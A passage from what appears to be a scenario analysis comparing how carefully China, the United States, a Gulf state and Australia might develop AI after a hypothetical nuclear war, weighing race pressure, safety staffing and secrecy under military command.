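| China in case B | Possibly, as nobody attacked it | Partly, with fewer known specialists | Uncertain, as American power may return |
| A Gulf state in case C | Unknown | Only with a foreign team | No, its lead could be brief |
| Australia in case C | Probably | A little | Only if it acquired many more processors |
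| United States in case D | Mixed, because it needs workers | Partly, after losing staff | Yes, if China suffers similar losses |

The United States has the best chance of being careful in the first years of case A, before Chinese factories could catch up. But if American leaders believed China had halted production at Taiwan's fabs to hold back American AI, they might use every processor they had to finish first.

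China in case B is harder to judge. Its leaders would have seen a nuclear war destroy two rivals while China escaped attack, which might make them cautious or convince them that this was their chance to get ahead. A Chinese government that expected American data centres to have electricity again soon would have a reason to hurry, but it would be under less pressure if Taiwan sold it large numbers of processors. China has capable safety researchers, though the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades in July 2025. Its index gives credit for public disclosure, which is less common among Chinese companies, so their private safety work may be better than the grades suggest.

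A Gulf state would have the weakest position in case C if it depended on a few foreign engineers and expected to lose its lead when an American site regained power. It could improve its chances by recruiting safety researchers as well as people who train models. Any of these candidates might keep more of its work secret under military command, and outside researchers would be less likely to notice a mistake.
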